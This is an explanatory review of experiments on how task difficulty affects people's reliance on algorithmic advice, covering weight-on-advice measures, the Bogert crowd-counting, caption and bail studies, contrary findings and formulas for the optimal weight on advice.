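# Task difficulty and reliance on algorithmic advice in experiments

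## How do experiments measure difficulty and reliance?

Algorithmic advice is an answer or estimate labelled as coming from an algorithm or AI system, which a person may follow, adjust or ignore. For example, a bank clerk may see a program's forecast before deciding on a loan, or a doctor may read a scan with a program's diagnosis beside it. Psychologists have run experiments on advice between people since at least the 1990s. Researchers now use the same methods to study algorithmic advice, along with newer methods from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers.

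In several of these experiments, including some in which people estimate the size of crowds in photographs, people rely more on an algorithm when the task is harder. Other experiments found no such effect, or the opposite. There are at least three possible explanations for greater reliance on harder tasks. People may think they err more than the algorithm does, they may want to save the effort of checking it, or they may take the feeling of difficulty itself as a cue to defer. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what an experimenter meant by "harder" and "rely", and researchers use both words for several things.

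### The judge-advisor design

In a judge-advisor experiment, a person answers a question, sees advice, and then answers again. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015), for example, 27 students estimated the airline distance between pairs of European Union capitals in 60 trials. In each trial, the student typed a first estimate, rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7, saw the estimate of a supposed earlier participant, and gave a second estimate and confidence rating. The five most accurate students won cinema vouchers, which gave the students a reason to use good advice.

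The usual score is the weight on advice, the share of the distance from first answer to advice that the person moves:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and gives a final answer of 150, they have moved 50 of the 100 points toward the advice, for a score of 0.5. Someone who stays at 100 scores 0, and someone who copies the advice scores 1. Experimenters can also show two groups the same number, labeled as an algorithm's advice for one group and a person's for the other. Researchers call it algorithm appreciation when people give more weight to the number labeled as an algorithm's, and algorithm aversion when they give it less.

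On average, people move less than halfway from their first estimate toward the advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. The average weight was 32 per cent when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested good advice. Whether people should move further depends on how accurate they and the adviser are, which the weight does not measure.

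The formula also has no value when the first guess equals the advice, and when the two are very close, a small adjustment can produce an extreme score. For example, with a first guess of 100 and advice of 102, a final answer of 105 scores 2.5. Scores below 0 or above 1 occur in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and researchers commonly reset them to 0 or 1, as Schultze and colleagues did.

Different behaviour can also produce the same average weight. A mean of 0.4 may come from everybody moving two-fifths of the way towards the advice, or from two people in five copying it while the rest ignore it. Schultze and colleagues point out that a factor could change how often people adjust, how far they adjust, or both. Advice can affect people even when its weight is zero. Their student participants hardly moved towards advice close to their own estimates, but they became more confident.

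### Measures for right-or-wrong answers

In many tasks, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay or finding the one true exit from a maze, a person can't choose an answer partway between their own and the AI's. For these tasks, researchers often measure how often the person's final answer matches the AI's (agreement), or how often a person who first disagreed changes to the AI's answer (switching).

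Agreement can be mistaken for reliance, because a person and an AI can agree without either influencing the other. If a question has two possible answers and each gets 80 per cent right, with unrelated errors, they will agree 68 per cent of the time even if the person never looks at the AI's answer. If the task becomes harder for the person alone, so that unaided accuracy drops to 60 per cent, agreement falls to 56 per cent. A reader might wrongly conclude that difficulty made people less willing to rely on the AI.

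Switching avoids this problem because it counts only disagreements. But in the same example, a person who could spot every error, their own and the AI's, would switch more often on the harder task, because the AI is right in nearly three-quarters of the disagreements on that task and in half of them on the easier one.

The share of advice people accept does not show whether they were right to accept it. In *A Survey of AI Reliance*, Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024) define reliance as following AI advice, overreliance as following incorrect advice, and underreliance as not following correct advice. Suppose an AI gives fifty answers, forty of them right. One person accepts the forty right answers and rejects the other ten. Another accepts thirty-two right answers and eight wrong ones. Both have accepted 80 per cent of the answers, but only the second has overrelied. In *AI Reliance and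 Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) say that researchers still have a limited understanding of how reliance relates to the quality of decisions.

Overreliance is measured as the share of wrong AI answers that a person accepts. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) used this definition in five studies, in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In the example above, the second person accepted eight of ten wrong answers, which is an overreliance of 80 per cent. An experiment in which the AI never errs cannot measure overreliance, however often participants accept its answers.

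The figure should also be compared with chance. Someone guessing at random among four exits will pick the AI's wrong exit a quarter of the time. With only two possible answers, that would rise to half, which is one reason Vasconcelos and colleagues chose a task with four.

Not everyone computes it this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, print a narrower formula: correct first answers that the person changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. The gap can be large. Say the AI gives ten wrong answers. The person had already made the same mistake on four, and abandons a correct answer on three more. By the first definition overreliance is 70 per cent. If the person also disagreed at first with ten of the AI's correct answers, there were sixteen disagreements in all, and the narrower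 formula gives 19 per cent. Harder tasks can widen the gap, since they produce more mistakes that the person would have made anyway. (The same appendix prints the weight on advice upside down, which would turn the 0.5 of the earlier example into 2.)

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures that exclude cases where the person and the AI were both wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the correct answer when they were first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when they were first right and the AI was wrong. Both measures require a record of the person's first answer.

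Participants in a judge-advisor experiment must answer before seeing any advice, so they have already spent much of the effort that the advice might have saved. In the maze studies, participants saw the AI's suggestion together with the maze and could accept it without tracing a path. Experimenters therefore have a better chance of seeing whether people defer to save work with the maze design than with a judge-advisor experiment.

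In delegation experiments, people decide whether to hand the whole task to the algorithm, often before seeing its answer. Their choice shows whom they would rather have do the job, but it doesn't capture partial use, such as moving a third of the way towards the algorithm's estimate. Willingness to pay measures the preference in money. Vasconcelos and colleagues came close to this in their fifth study, with 76 people, by estimating the financial value that participants attached to the AI's explanations. Prices can be compared across tasks, but they don't show what the buyer is paying for. Someone who pays more for help on a hard task may want a better answer or less work.

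### Four meanings of difficulty

Human difficulty is how often unaided people get a task wrong or, for estimates, how far off they are. It is separate from effort. Adding up forty prices by hand is tedious, but most people get the right total. Guessing the year of Munich's first Oktoberfest takes a moment, but the guess will probably be wrong. Someone who defers to an algorithm is likely saving work on the first task and making up for a lack of knowledge on the second.

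Some questions are hard because the outcome is unpredictable. Nobody can work out next month's share price by trying harder, and the same uncertainty limits the algorithm. Bailey and colleagues compared objective estimates with subjective or uncertain ones and found that people gave advice more weight on the subjective or uncertain ones, though only when the adviser was described neutrally. That category includes both stock forecasts and ratings of service providers, which are partly matters of taste, so the result is only limited evidence about the effect of unpredictability itself.

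AI difficulty is how often the AI gets the same task wrong, and it need not follow human difficulty. The maze studies deliberately kept the two separate. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares, and the simulated AI was right 80 per cent of the time at every size. The studies also spread its errors evenly over short, medium and long solution paths so that participants would not notice a pattern. This design isolates the effect of human difficulty, but it leaves out a risk that exists outside the laboratory, where an AI may fail more often on the large mazes that people also find harder.

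Complexity differs from difficulty, though the word is often used in its place. *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) measures complexity by counting the pieces of information a task contains, the steps it requires and any changes in either along the way, regardless of the ability of the person doing it. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend from seven facts and an AI's prediction scores 8 for information. An eighth useful fact would raise that score but might well make the prediction easier. The step count also includes every question in a session, so a study with 210 questions about a glass factory scores 420. A score that high is a good reason to expect fatigue, but it is a poor measure of how hard any one question was.

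Bigger or busier tasks are not always harder, so experimenters need to check difficulty, most directly by having people do the task without advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave their mazes to six online workers, then dropped any easy maze that at least one worker failed and any medium or hard maze that all six solved. With only six people, this check is coarse. It separates the easy mazes from the rest but cannot establish that the largest mazes were harder than the medium ones. For estimation tasks, experimenters can measure difficulty by the size of people's errors. Schultze and colleagues had 30 people date 60 events in German history and used the average error on each event as its difficulty.

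Confidence ratings measure how hard a task feels, which may not match how often people fail, because people can be sure of a wrong answer. Time is a rough guide to effort. Participants who saw only the largest mazes had half as many as the easy and medium group and took about the same total time, so they spent roughly twice as long on each maze. Time can also mislead, because people who give up finish quickly. An experiment that reports accuracy, confidence and time together is much more useful for explaining why people defer than one that reports only one of them.

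### The distance trap

Weight on advice is a flawed measure, especially for hard tasks, because it can change with difficulty even if people feel no differently about the adviser. If the advice is reasonably accurate, people who make larger errors start out further from it, and the score varies with that distance.

Schultze and colleagues tested the earlier belief that people give advice steadily less weight the further it lies from their own estimates. They suspected that earlier researchers, who had sorted distances into a few broad categories, had missed how people treat advice close to their own estimates. In six experiments with 344 people, a computer generated most of the advice by shifting each person's first estimate by a preset percentage, ranging from 5 to 75 per cent and later up to 150 per cent. For historical dates, it used multiples of the typical error instead. The weight people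 gave the advice rose steeply from near to moderately distant advice, peaked at about 64 per cent away, and then fell slightly. The rise appeared in all six experiments, but the decline was statistically reliable in only three and not in the pooled data.

Most of the rise came from people who did not change their estimates at all. In the first experiment, participants kept their first estimate in about 80 per cent of cases when the advice was nearest to it, presumably because the advice seemed nearly the same as their own answer. When the advice was farther away, the size of people's adjustments grew roughly in proportion to its distance.

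On the curve that Schultze and colleagues fitted to all their data, people give advice a weight of roughly 0.2 when it is 10 per cent away from their own estimate and roughly 0.3 when it is 50 per cent away. If an easy task leaves people 10 per cent from the advice and a hard one leaves them 50 per cent away, a study of difficulty could therefore find that the weight rises by half even though people's attitude to the advice hasn't changed. The supposed advisers in these experiments were human, and the curve for an algorithm may be different, but there is no obvious reason for the problem to disappear.

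Experimenters can fix the distance between the advice and each person's first guess by generating the advice from that guess, but then they can't control how accurate the advice is. Or they can use real advice, record the distance and compare answers at equal distances. They must then decide what counts as equal, because twenty years is far off for an event most people can date to within five years but close for one they miss by fifty. One solution is to measure distance in multiples of the typical error, as Schultze and colleagues did for the historical dates. They found the steep rise too.

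### How seldom researchers measure difficulty

Few experiments on AI advice take task difficulty into account. Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. They write that task difficulty "is often not considered". Their tables list two studies that varied it and four that collected ratings of perceived complexity, which may refer to the task or to the AI system. Salimzadeh and colleagues had found much the same in 127 articles from 2019 to 2022, and cite three that considered complexity when designing the task.

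The 22 experiments also differed in how they measured reliance. Thirteen reported overreliance, eight agreement, eight switching, and only one the weight on advice. This is partly because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only how much people relied on advice. Still, a finding that people "rely more" on advice when tasks are hard may mean that they moved their estimates further towards the advised number in one experiment and that they accepted more wrong answers in another, and no formula converts one measure into the other.

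## Do people rely more on algorithms when a task is harder?

The most direct evidence that people rely more on algorithms when a task is harder comes from three online experiments by Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*. They asked 1,500 people to estimate the size of crowds in photographs, showed them advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or a large group of people, and let them answer again. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods for all three experiments before collecting the data.

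They concluded that people rely more on an algorithm, compared with a crowd of other people, as a task gets harder. People gave much more weight to advice from both sources on the harder photographs, as Gino and Moore had found in 2007 for advice from other people. The increase was slightly larger when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm.

### The crowd-counting experiments

Each participant saw ten photographs, five easy and five hard, in random order. The crowds ranged from 15 people in the easiest photograph to 5,000 in the hardest. To make an easy photograph, the researchers cut out the bottom left or bottom right quarter of a hard one and enlarged it to the same size. The two versions therefore differed mainly in how many people they showed.

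Participants typed a first guess and rated, from 1 to 4, their confidence that it was within 10 per cent of the correct count. Then they saw the advice and answered both questions again. The advice was labelled as coming from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images similar to this one" or "the average guess of 5000 other people". The number was the same under both labels, and in the first two experiments it was always the correct count. Any difference in how people responded to the two labels must therefore come from what they believed about algorithms and crowds.

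In the first experiment, each participant saw only one of the labels. In the second, everyone saw each label five times. In the third, each participant again saw only one label, but half of the advice was twice the true number.

Bogert and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In the first experiment, they paid each person $1.50, plus 50 cents if that person's final answers were among the most accurate fifth. Participants knew that the most accurate would get a bonus but not how much. Participants did find the hard photographs harder. Their first guesses were less accurate, they took longer, and they rated their confidence about 0.6 points lower.

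The first experiment started with 611 people and kept 530 for analysis. The researchers removed 16 people for duplicate internet addresses, 48 for failing one of two checks, three for not consenting to the use of their data, and 14 for always copying or always ignoring the advice. The second experiment started with 593 people and kept 514. The third started with 673 and kept about 460, partly because the terms of the funding excluded the 100 people who said they were in the army. The exact figure is unclear because Bogert (2021), in *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*, the dissertation that reprints the three experiments with their supplement, gives 456 in one place and 461 in another, while the listed exclusions leave 457.

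Excluding people who always copied or always ignored the advice makes the effect of difficulty look larger than it was, because their weight on advice was the same for easy and hard photographs. The second experiment excluded 67 such people, and including them would shrink the effects by roughly 12 per cent. But there was a reason to exclude them, since several had emailed to explain that they took an instruction to note the source of the advice as an instruction to type in the advice.

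### A large effect of difficulty and a small effect of the label

In the simplest analysis of the first experiment, hard photographs raised the weight on advice by 0.150. When the analysis separated the two labels, the rise was 0.132 for the crowd's advice and 0.169 for the algorithm's, a difference of 0.037. With all the control variables included, that difference was 0.036 in the first experiment, 0.038 in the second and 0.037 in the third.

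The table shows the weights implied by the supplement's coefficients for a participant of average accuracy. The weights for the third experiment are also calculated at average confidence and for a photograph midway through the session, and they combine correct and incorrect advice.

| Experiment | Crowd, easy | Algorithm, easy | Crowd, hard | Algorithm, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
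| 2 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

About three-quarters of the increase in weight on the algorithm's advice also appeared when people thought the advice came from a crowd. The remaining quarter, an extra weight of 0.037, is small in practice. If someone's first guess is 400 people below the advice, it moves their final answer about 15 people closer to the advice.

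Whether the algorithm label mattered more on hard photographs also depends on how one compares the weights. In the first experiment, the label raised the weight people gave the advice by about 26 per cent on easy photographs and 27 per cent on hard ones, and in the third it raised the weight by about 36 per cent on both. People who always gave an algorithm a quarter or a third more weight than a crowd, however hard the task, would have produced nearly the same results. In the second experiment, however, the label raised the weight by about 12 per cent on easy photographs and 16 per cent on hard ones. The label made no reliable difference on the easy photographs in that experiment, so Bogert and colleagues attribute its whole effect to the hard ones.

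The statistical evidence for the extra rise is fairly good but not overwhelming. In each experiment, a result that large would turn up about 3 or 4 per cent of the time if the label had no extra effect on hard photographs. Getting almost the same estimate three times is much more convincing than getting it once. The three estimates average 0.037, with a margin of error of about 0.02.

That margin may be too narrow. People differ in how strongly they respond to difficulty, and an analysis that ignores this will overstate its precision. Bogert and colleagues say in one place that their regression allows for such differences (with "random slopes") and in another that it allows only for differences in people's general willingness to take advice (with "random intercepts"). They also sized their first sample to detect a difference between the two labels, which takes fewer people than detecting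 a change in that difference. All participants in an experiment saw the same ten photographs, so it's hard to know how much the result depends on them.

The larger effect (the extra weight people gave all advice on hard photographs) has a more serious problem, the distance trap. The advice was the correct answer, so the larger errors people made on these photographs also put them further from the advice. That distance alone could explain some or all of the rise of 0.13 to 0.15 in weight.

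Bogert and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of first guesses, but their adjustment doesn't solve this problem because they ranked each guess against other people's guesses for the same photograph. The middle guess gets the same rank whether it is 10 per cent off on an easy photograph or 60 per cent off on a hard one, so the ranks don't show how much larger the errors were on hard photographs. Accuracy did matter within a photograph. In the first experiment, the least accurate guessers gave the advice about 0.20 more weight than the most accurate ones, as one would expect if distance affects the weight (or if people have some idea of how bad their guesses are).

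The comparison between the labels mostly avoids this problem. The researchers assigned the labels at random, and in the first experiment the two groups' first guesses were about equally accurate, so both groups started about the same distance from the advice.

(There is also an oddity in the scoring. The formula that the researchers print counts any movement as movement towards the advice, even if the person moved away from it. But they also write that they dropped scores below minus one, which that formula cannot produce, so they may have used the ordinary formula after all.)

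Confidence showed the same pattern as the weight on advice. People became more confident after seeing advice, and labeling the advice as an algorithm's increased this gain by 6 to 7 percentage points more on hard photographs than on easy ones. The researchers had predicted that people would spend less time on their second answers when an algorithm advised them, especially on hard photographs, but none of the three experiments supported this. Bogert suggests that time may be a poor measure of effort here, because Mechanical Turk pays by the job, which gives everyone a reason to hurry.

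In the first experiment, people in the algorithm group spent slightly less time on each photograph before they saw advice about it, which hints that they were saving effort. The groups did not differ on the first photograph, so the later difference may have been a response to advice they had already received. The evidence is weak, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 4.5 per cent of the time and the researchers had not predicted it.

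### Wrong advice on hard photographs

The advice in the first two experiments was never wrong, so they can't show overreliance on hard tasks. The third experiment comes closer to testing this, because half of the advice was correct and half was twice the true number. Bogert and colleagues chose that error after a pilot with advice that was 50, 100 or 150 per cent too high. On the easy photographs, people gave correct advice more weight than incorrect advice, by 0.114 when they thought it came from a crowd and by 0.149 when they thought it came from an algorithm. Bogert and colleagues take this to mean that people penalise an algorithm more than a crowd for bad advice, though the difference is only just significant.

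Their regression also shows that people discounted bad advice less on hard photographs than on easy ones. The term for the combination of good advice and a hard photograph has a value of −0.146. Because the researchers coded correct advice as 1 and hard photographs as 1, this means that the extra weight given to correct advice was 0.146 lower on hard photographs. It fell from 0.149 to 0.003 for the algorithm's advice and from 0.114 to −0.032 for the crowd's. The researchers describe the term as showing that difficulty changed the effect of bad advice, which a reader could easily take to mean that people discounted bad advice more on hard photographs.

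People therefore barely distinguished good advice from bad on the hard photographs. Bogert confirms the direction of this effect in the dissertation, which reports support for the hypothesis that bad advice lowers reliance more on easy questions than on hard ones.

The same coefficients show that most of the added reliance on hard photographs was on incorrect advice, which was twice as high as it should have been. At a given level of confidence, hard photographs raised the weight on the algorithm's correct advice by 0.058 and on its incorrect advice by 0.204. For the crowd's advice, the increases were 0.021 and 0.167.

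When the task was harder, people needed advice more and were also less able to judge it. If a photograph shows 15 people and the advice is 30, anyone can count them and see that the advice is wrong, but if it shows 5,000 and the advice is 10,000, almost nobody can tell by looking.

The weights people put on bad advice show that they couldn't recognise it, but not how much accuracy they lost by following it. Moving part of the way towards a wrong number can make an estimate more accurate. Suppose the true number is 1,000 and the advice is 2,000. Someone who first guesses 600 and moves halfway towards the advice ends at 1,300, so their error falls from 400 to 300. Someone who first guesses 900 and also moves halfway ends at 1,450, so their error rises from 100 to 450.

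The third experiment also doesn't show whether the extra 0.037 for the algorithm on hard photographs came from more reliance on good advice, bad advice or both. The regression has a term for each pair of factors (label and difficulty, label and quality, difficulty and quality), but none for all three together.

### Captions and bail

Counting people in a photograph has a right answer, and people might well expect software to do it better than they can. Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold for tasks involving negotiation or creative work. In the dissertation, Bogert tested one negotiation task and one creative task, again comparing an algorithm's advice with a crowd's.

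In the creative task, 419 people wrote captions for ten images. The easy images were landscapes, which needed an accurate caption, and the hard ones were cartoons from the *New Yorker*, which needed a funny one. After writing each caption, participants saw a recommended one and chose to keep their own, adjust it, write a new one or use the recommendation. A researcher had written the recommended captions for the landscapes, while those for the cartoons had won the magazine's caption contest.

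The algorithm label had no detectable effect on what people did with the advice for either easy or hard images. In the simplest analysis, people changed their captions somewhat more for the cartoons, but that difference disappeared when Bogert controlled for confidence and other factors. People were less confident about the cartoons, so the difference may have disappeared only because lower confidence accounts for it.

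In the negotiation task, 353 people set bail, the money that a defendant must pay to stay out of jail until trial. Bogert uses McGrath's classification of group tasks, in which this counts as a conflict of interest, here between the defendant and the public. Participants read scenarios based on real hearings, set an amount, saw the amount that an algorithm or 5,000 people had supposedly recommended, and then set their own amount again.

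Bogert had trouble making some bail decisions harder than others, and tried seven methods in pilot tests, such as giving people more or less information about the defendant. In the end, Bogert told participants that a judge had found the case easy or hard, though no judge had rated the cases and the labels were random. Three judges Bogert asked said that all bail decisions are about equally difficult.

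Participants spent about 31 per cent longer on their first answer when the difficulty label led them to think a case was hard, and they were less confident in their final answer. But they didn't give the advice more weight. The estimated effect on that weight was −0.029 for difficulty and 0.029 for the algorithm label, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The extra effect of the algorithm label on hard cases was −0.002.

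The bail experiment provides much stronger evidence against one of the two crowd-photograph findings than the other. The margin of error for its estimate of the general effect of difficulty runs from about −0.08 to 0.02, which rules out a rise of 0.13 like the one in the first crowd experiment. For the extra effect of the algorithm label, the margin of error runs from about −0.08 to 0.07, and the effect of 0.037 found for the crowd photographs is well within that range. The bail experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably, so its results do not rule one out.

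Bogert's claim that the type of task was almost certainly the reason the results changed is too strong, because what made the task "hard" changed as well. In the first experiments it was the number of people in a photograph, in the second the need to be funny, and in the third a sentence about a judge's opinion. The bail result might mean that difficulty doesn't increase reliance when there is no correct answer, or only that telling people a case is hard does little to make it hard.

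Difficulty and the source of advice explained little of how much weight people gave advice, even where they had an effect. Bogert combined the data from the first crowd experiment, the captions and the bail cases. People's confidence in their first answer accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in the weight they gave advice, and the type of task for roughly another 4 per cent. The algorithm label and difficulty together added about 1 per cent.

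### Experiments that found no effect or the opposite

Bogert and colleagues cite two earlier works that disagree with theirs. They say the first, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), found that difficulty does not affect people's preference for an algorithm's advice. The evidence for this is much more limited than that summary suggests.

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They all received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the correct answer. The weight on advice was 0.45 among those who thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those who thought it came from other people. After their second answer, participants rated the task's difficulty, and Logg and colleagues found no correlation between these ratings and the weight on advice in either group.

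Everybody saw the same photograph, so Logg and colleagues compared people who found the task harder with people who found it easier, rather than a hard task with an easy one. A person can find a task hard because they are bad at it, are modest, or thought about it longer. Participants also rated the difficulty after seeing the advice, which may have changed how hard the task seemed. With about 100 people per label, a correlation would have to reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant. The result doesn't contradict the crowd experiments, because Logg and colleagues tested something else.

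Logg and colleagues also found that people prefer an algorithm's advice even on quite subjective questions. When 286 people predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable a stranger would find a potential date, they gave advice a weight of 0.38 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.26 if they thought it came from people. For predictions of a song's rank in the charts, the weights were 0.37 and 0.21. So if the algorithm label made no difference for captions, this can't be only because captions are a matter of taste.

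The other contrary result comes from *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020), a study of an eight-month tournament in which unpaid volunteers predicted political and economic outcomes, such as the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar on a given day. One group could see charts of past data and a computer model's forecast, while another could see only the charts.

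The volunteers didn't record a forecast before seeing the model's, so Abeliuk and colleagues could not calculate anyone's weight on advice directly. They estimated an average weight for each question by comparing people who saw the model's forecast with people who didn't. Suppose the model's forecast for an event is 60 per cent, and people's forecasts average 40 per cent if they can't see it and 43 per cent if they can. The people who saw it seem to have moved 3 of the 20 points towards the model, for a weight of 0.15. The actual calculation also uses the spread of the forecasts, because forecasts get closer together when people all move towards the same number.

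Abeliuk and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by the accuracy of the group that could not see the model. People gave the model an average weight of only 0.14. On questions that were one standard deviation harder than average (a typical amount of variation between questions), the weight was lower by about 0.02, or about 0.12.

This result is weak. It was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Abeliuk and colleagues considered only effects larger than about 0.04 big enough to matter, and this one is half that size. They also measured how much the forecasters disagreed with one another, which resembles difficulty. Here the effect ran the other way, with more reliance on the model when forecasters disagreed more, but it was not reliable either.

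The paper's results section reports that forecasters trust the model less on harder questions, which matches the coefficients. Its discussion contradicts this by stating that forecasters use advice mainly when the task is difficult, which the coefficients don't support.

The study by Abeliuk and colleagues is still useful because it handles distance better than the crowd experiments do. Its analysis included the distance between people's own forecasts and the model's. People gave the model more weight when its forecast was further from their own, by about 0.06 for each standard deviation of distance in the main analysis. Once distance was taken into account, difficulty no longer raised reliance. If the same were true of the crowd photographs, much of the large effect of difficulty there would come from distance.

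The two designs differ in too many other ways to settle whether people rely more on algorithms when a task is harder. The forecasters were volunteers who followed questions for months and could do research, while the crowd counters were paid by the job and finished in about ten minutes. The tournament had no group that received human advice, so it can't show whether people prefer algorithms to other people on hard questions. Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that a low weight on the model could mean either that people distrusted it or that they were confident in their own forecasts.

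### Does the kind of difficulty explain the disagreement?

People may rely more on an algorithm when a task is hard for them but probably not for the algorithm. People lack the patience and eyesight to count 5,000 people in a photograph, but software doesn't have those limits. Participants therefore have some reason to think that the algorithm's advantage grows with the number of people pictured. They have less reason to think this of the average guess of 5,000 other people, because those people were guessing too. This would explain why participants give more weight to both kinds of advice when the task is harder, and why the increase is larger for the algorithm's advice.

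Forecasts are often hard because the outcome is unpredictable, which also limits the computer model. People then have no particular reason to rely on the model more, and in the tournament they relied on it slightly less.

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) argue that people turn away from algorithms where outcomes are hard to predict.

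This explanation also fits the bail cases, because telling participants that a judge found a case hard gives them no reason to think an algorithm would find it easier. It fits the captions less well. People may well have doubted that software could be funny, but then they should have preferred the crowd's advice for the cartoons, and they didn't.

The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues is evidence against this explanation, because it found that people gave neutrally described advisers more weight on subjective or uncertain tasks. But most of the evidence in that literature is about human advisers, and people might treat algorithms differently.

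The forecasters also couldn't know in advance which questions would be hard. Abeliuk and colleagues measured difficulty by how accurate the forecasts were, and some questions probably scored as difficult only because of a late surprise. A forecaster who felt sure before the surprise had no reason to seek help. The small drop in reliance on these questions might therefore reflect misplaced confidence rather than a judgement about what the model could predict.

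The kind of difficulty changed between experiments only when the task also changed, so either could explain the different results. Testing the explanation would require varying the kind of difficulty within one task. For example, an experimenter could make some crowd photographs harder by including more people, and others harder by adding fog that hides part of the crowd from both people and software. People's unaided errors would need to be equally large in both sets, and the experimenter would compare answers that started equally far from the advice. If people gave the algorithm more weight for the large crowds but not for the foggy ones, the kind of difficulty would matter. If they gave it the same extra weight for both, they would be responding to their own difficulty without considering whether the algorithm shared it.

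## When should a harder task make people lean more on advice?

If accuracy is all that matters, people should lean more on an algorithm for a harder task only when the added difficulty reduces their own accuracy more than the algorithm's. They should give the advice the same weight as before if both get worse at the same rate, and less if the algorithm gets worse faster. People may also take advice to save effort.

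### The best weight for an estimate

Suppose a person and an algorithm each estimate the same number, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The variance of each one's errors is then the average squared error, and its square root measures the typical error. For example, a typical error of 10 means a variance of 100.

Call the person's variance P, the algorithm's variance A and the weight on advice w. The error in the final answer is (1 − w) times the person's error plus w times the algorithm's. If the two errors are independent, the expected squared error of the final answer is

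(1 − w)²P + w²A

Raising w shrinks the first part and enlarges the second. The total is smallest where its slope is zero:

−2(1 − w)P + 2wA = 0

Solving this for w gives the best weight, which is the person's variance divided by the sum of the two variances:

w = P / (P + A)

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, reach the same result by assuming that both errors follow a bell curve and finding the true value that best fits the two estimates. (The w in their main formula is the weight on the person's own estimate, so the formula looks reversed compared with this one.) They use squared errors because they make the mathematics easier. They write that measuring errors without squaring them would change how much better one strategy is than another, but not which is better.

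The table applies the formula to four pairs of typical errors. The last column gives the best weight when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, which means that the person and the algorithm tend to err in the same direction.

| Person's error | Algorithm's error | Best weight, independent errors | Error of final answer | Best weight, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
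| 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 14.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.8 | 8.9 | 1 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.2 | 17.9 | 0 |

A harder task should make people lean more on advice only if it increases their own error by a larger factor than the algorithm's. Suppose a person and an algorithm each have an error of 10 on an easy task. If a harder task doubles both errors, the best weight on the advice stays at 0.5. It rises to 0.8 if only the person's error doubles, and falls to 0.2 if the person's error doubles while the algorithm's quadruples.

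In the first crowd-counting experiment, participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.46 on easy photographs and 0.63 on hard ones. Assuming their errors were independent of the algorithm's, this increase would be right if the ratio of their error to the algorithm's was about 40 per cent higher on the hard photographs. Participants could only guess whether it was.

### Errors that the person and the algorithm share

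People and algorithms often make the same mistakes. For example, both may guess too low when a wall hides part of a crowd. Let C be the covariance of the two errors, which is their correlation multiplied by both typical errors. The expected squared error then has a third part:

(1 − w)²P + w²A + 2w(1 − w)C

Setting the slope to zero again gives

w = (P − C) / (P + A − 2C)

When C is zero, this is the same as the earlier formula. Shared error leaves the best weight at 0.5 when the two errors are equally large, but makes it more extreme when they are unequal, because the worse estimate then adds little to the better one. At a correlation of 0.5, a person with an error of 20 should copy an algorithm with an error of 10 and ignore one with an error of 40. At higher correlations, the formula gives these pairs weights above 1 or below 0, which would mean moving past the advice or away from it.

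Shared error also makes advice less useful, even when the best weight to give it stays the same. Averaging two estimates that each have an error of 10 gives an error of 7.1 if the errors are independent, 8.7 if their correlation is 0.5, and 10 if they are identical. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) make a similar point with a general model of decisions in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, where the value of the AI's advice depends on what it adds to what the person already knows.

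Suppose unforeseeable events add the same error, typically 30, to a person's and an algorithm's forecasts of a share price. The person's remaining error is typically 20 and the algorithm's is 10. The best weight on the algorithm is still 0.8, because the shared error cancels out of the formula. But their track records would look similar, with typical total errors of about 36 and 32, and someone who treated those errors as independent would give the algorithm a weight of only 0.57. Unpredictability is therefore not in itself a reason to rely more or less on an algorithm, though it can make a much better algorithm look only slightly better.

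There is some evidence that experts overlook the information they have in common with AI. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz on radiologists who used AI predictions. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and didn't allow for the correlation between the two.

### The rule for choices

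When people have to choose between two answers, they should follow whoever is likelier to be right on this item.

In the earlier example, a person gets 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions right and an algorithm gets 80 per cent right. When they disagree, the algorithm is right nearly three-quarters of the time. If they tend to make the same errors, they disagree less often, but the more accurate of the two is still usually right when they do.

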